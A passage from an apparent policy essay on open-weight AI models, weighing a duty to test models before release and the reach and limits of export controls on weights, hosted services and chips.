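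Companies differ too. Özcan and colleagues report that Anthropic judged its Opus 4 model to carry a potentially high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek openly published an R1 update that scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks are a poor measure of weapons risk, so the update may have been less dangerous, but no common test existed that could have shown this.

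A duty that only some developers obey can still delay the first release of a dangerous open model. Suppose that five developers are able to build such a model, and that each would independently publish one at a random time, after 12 months on average. The average wait for the first release is then 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 months. If three of them comply with the duty and never publish, the average wait becomes 12 ÷ 2 = 6 months, which gives defenders another 3.6 months.

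The gain is much smaller if one of the two is already far ahead of the others. Developers that comply may also lose customers to those that publish their weights. If the developers that publish test less, more people will build on models that nobody has examined carefully. That is a reason to keep the duty narrow in countries that adopt it alone, and to seek agreement on testing first, because rivals would give up much less by testing than by withholding their weights.

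Chinese developers might not ignore the duty indefinitely. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 without any known legal order, and has since put its name to a framework that recommends suspending releases that cross a red line. Özcan and colleagues also say the Chinese government might restrict open releases to protect its strategic interests.

### What export controls could add

Governments can use export controls to restrict foreign access to technology. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) mainly argues that these controls can still help once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. A government can't usefully require a licence for a file that people around the world are already copying, but it can act on unpublished weights, hosted services and chips.

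The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export control on a hosted service. It did not affect open models such as GLM-5.2, which both foreigners and Americans could still download. Such controls most restrict the developers that can still respond to misuse, and a government that uses them often could push customers towards models that nobody can withdraw.

An order against unpublished weights would fit the duty better. Such an order could stop an American developer from releasing a dangerous model until the developer had tested it, but it couldn't bind a foreign company that trained its model abroad.

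Chip controls do affect foreign developers by making training slower and more expensive. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters and China about 15%. Yet DeepSeek trained R1 under these controls, and smuggling weakens them. The US Justice Department broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 processors. In less than three weeks, they could supply the 2.1 million processor-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b.

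The controls are even less useful against people who only want to run or modify a published model. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, which three 80-gigabyte processors could provide. Renting all three at $2.50 an hour each would cost $7.50 an hour. A cloud company might notice a customer using them for an attack, but it would have to distinguish that customer from thousands doing ordinary work.

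Export controls could do more to support the duty if governments used chips as a bargaining tool. The United States could, for instance, approve sales to foreign developers that agreed to let outsiders test their models before publishing the weights. It would have to offer enough chips to make the deal worthwhile for developers, and check that they kept to it. Since the chips would also supply computing power for the next generation of models, the deal makes sense only if the tests affect what those developers publish.
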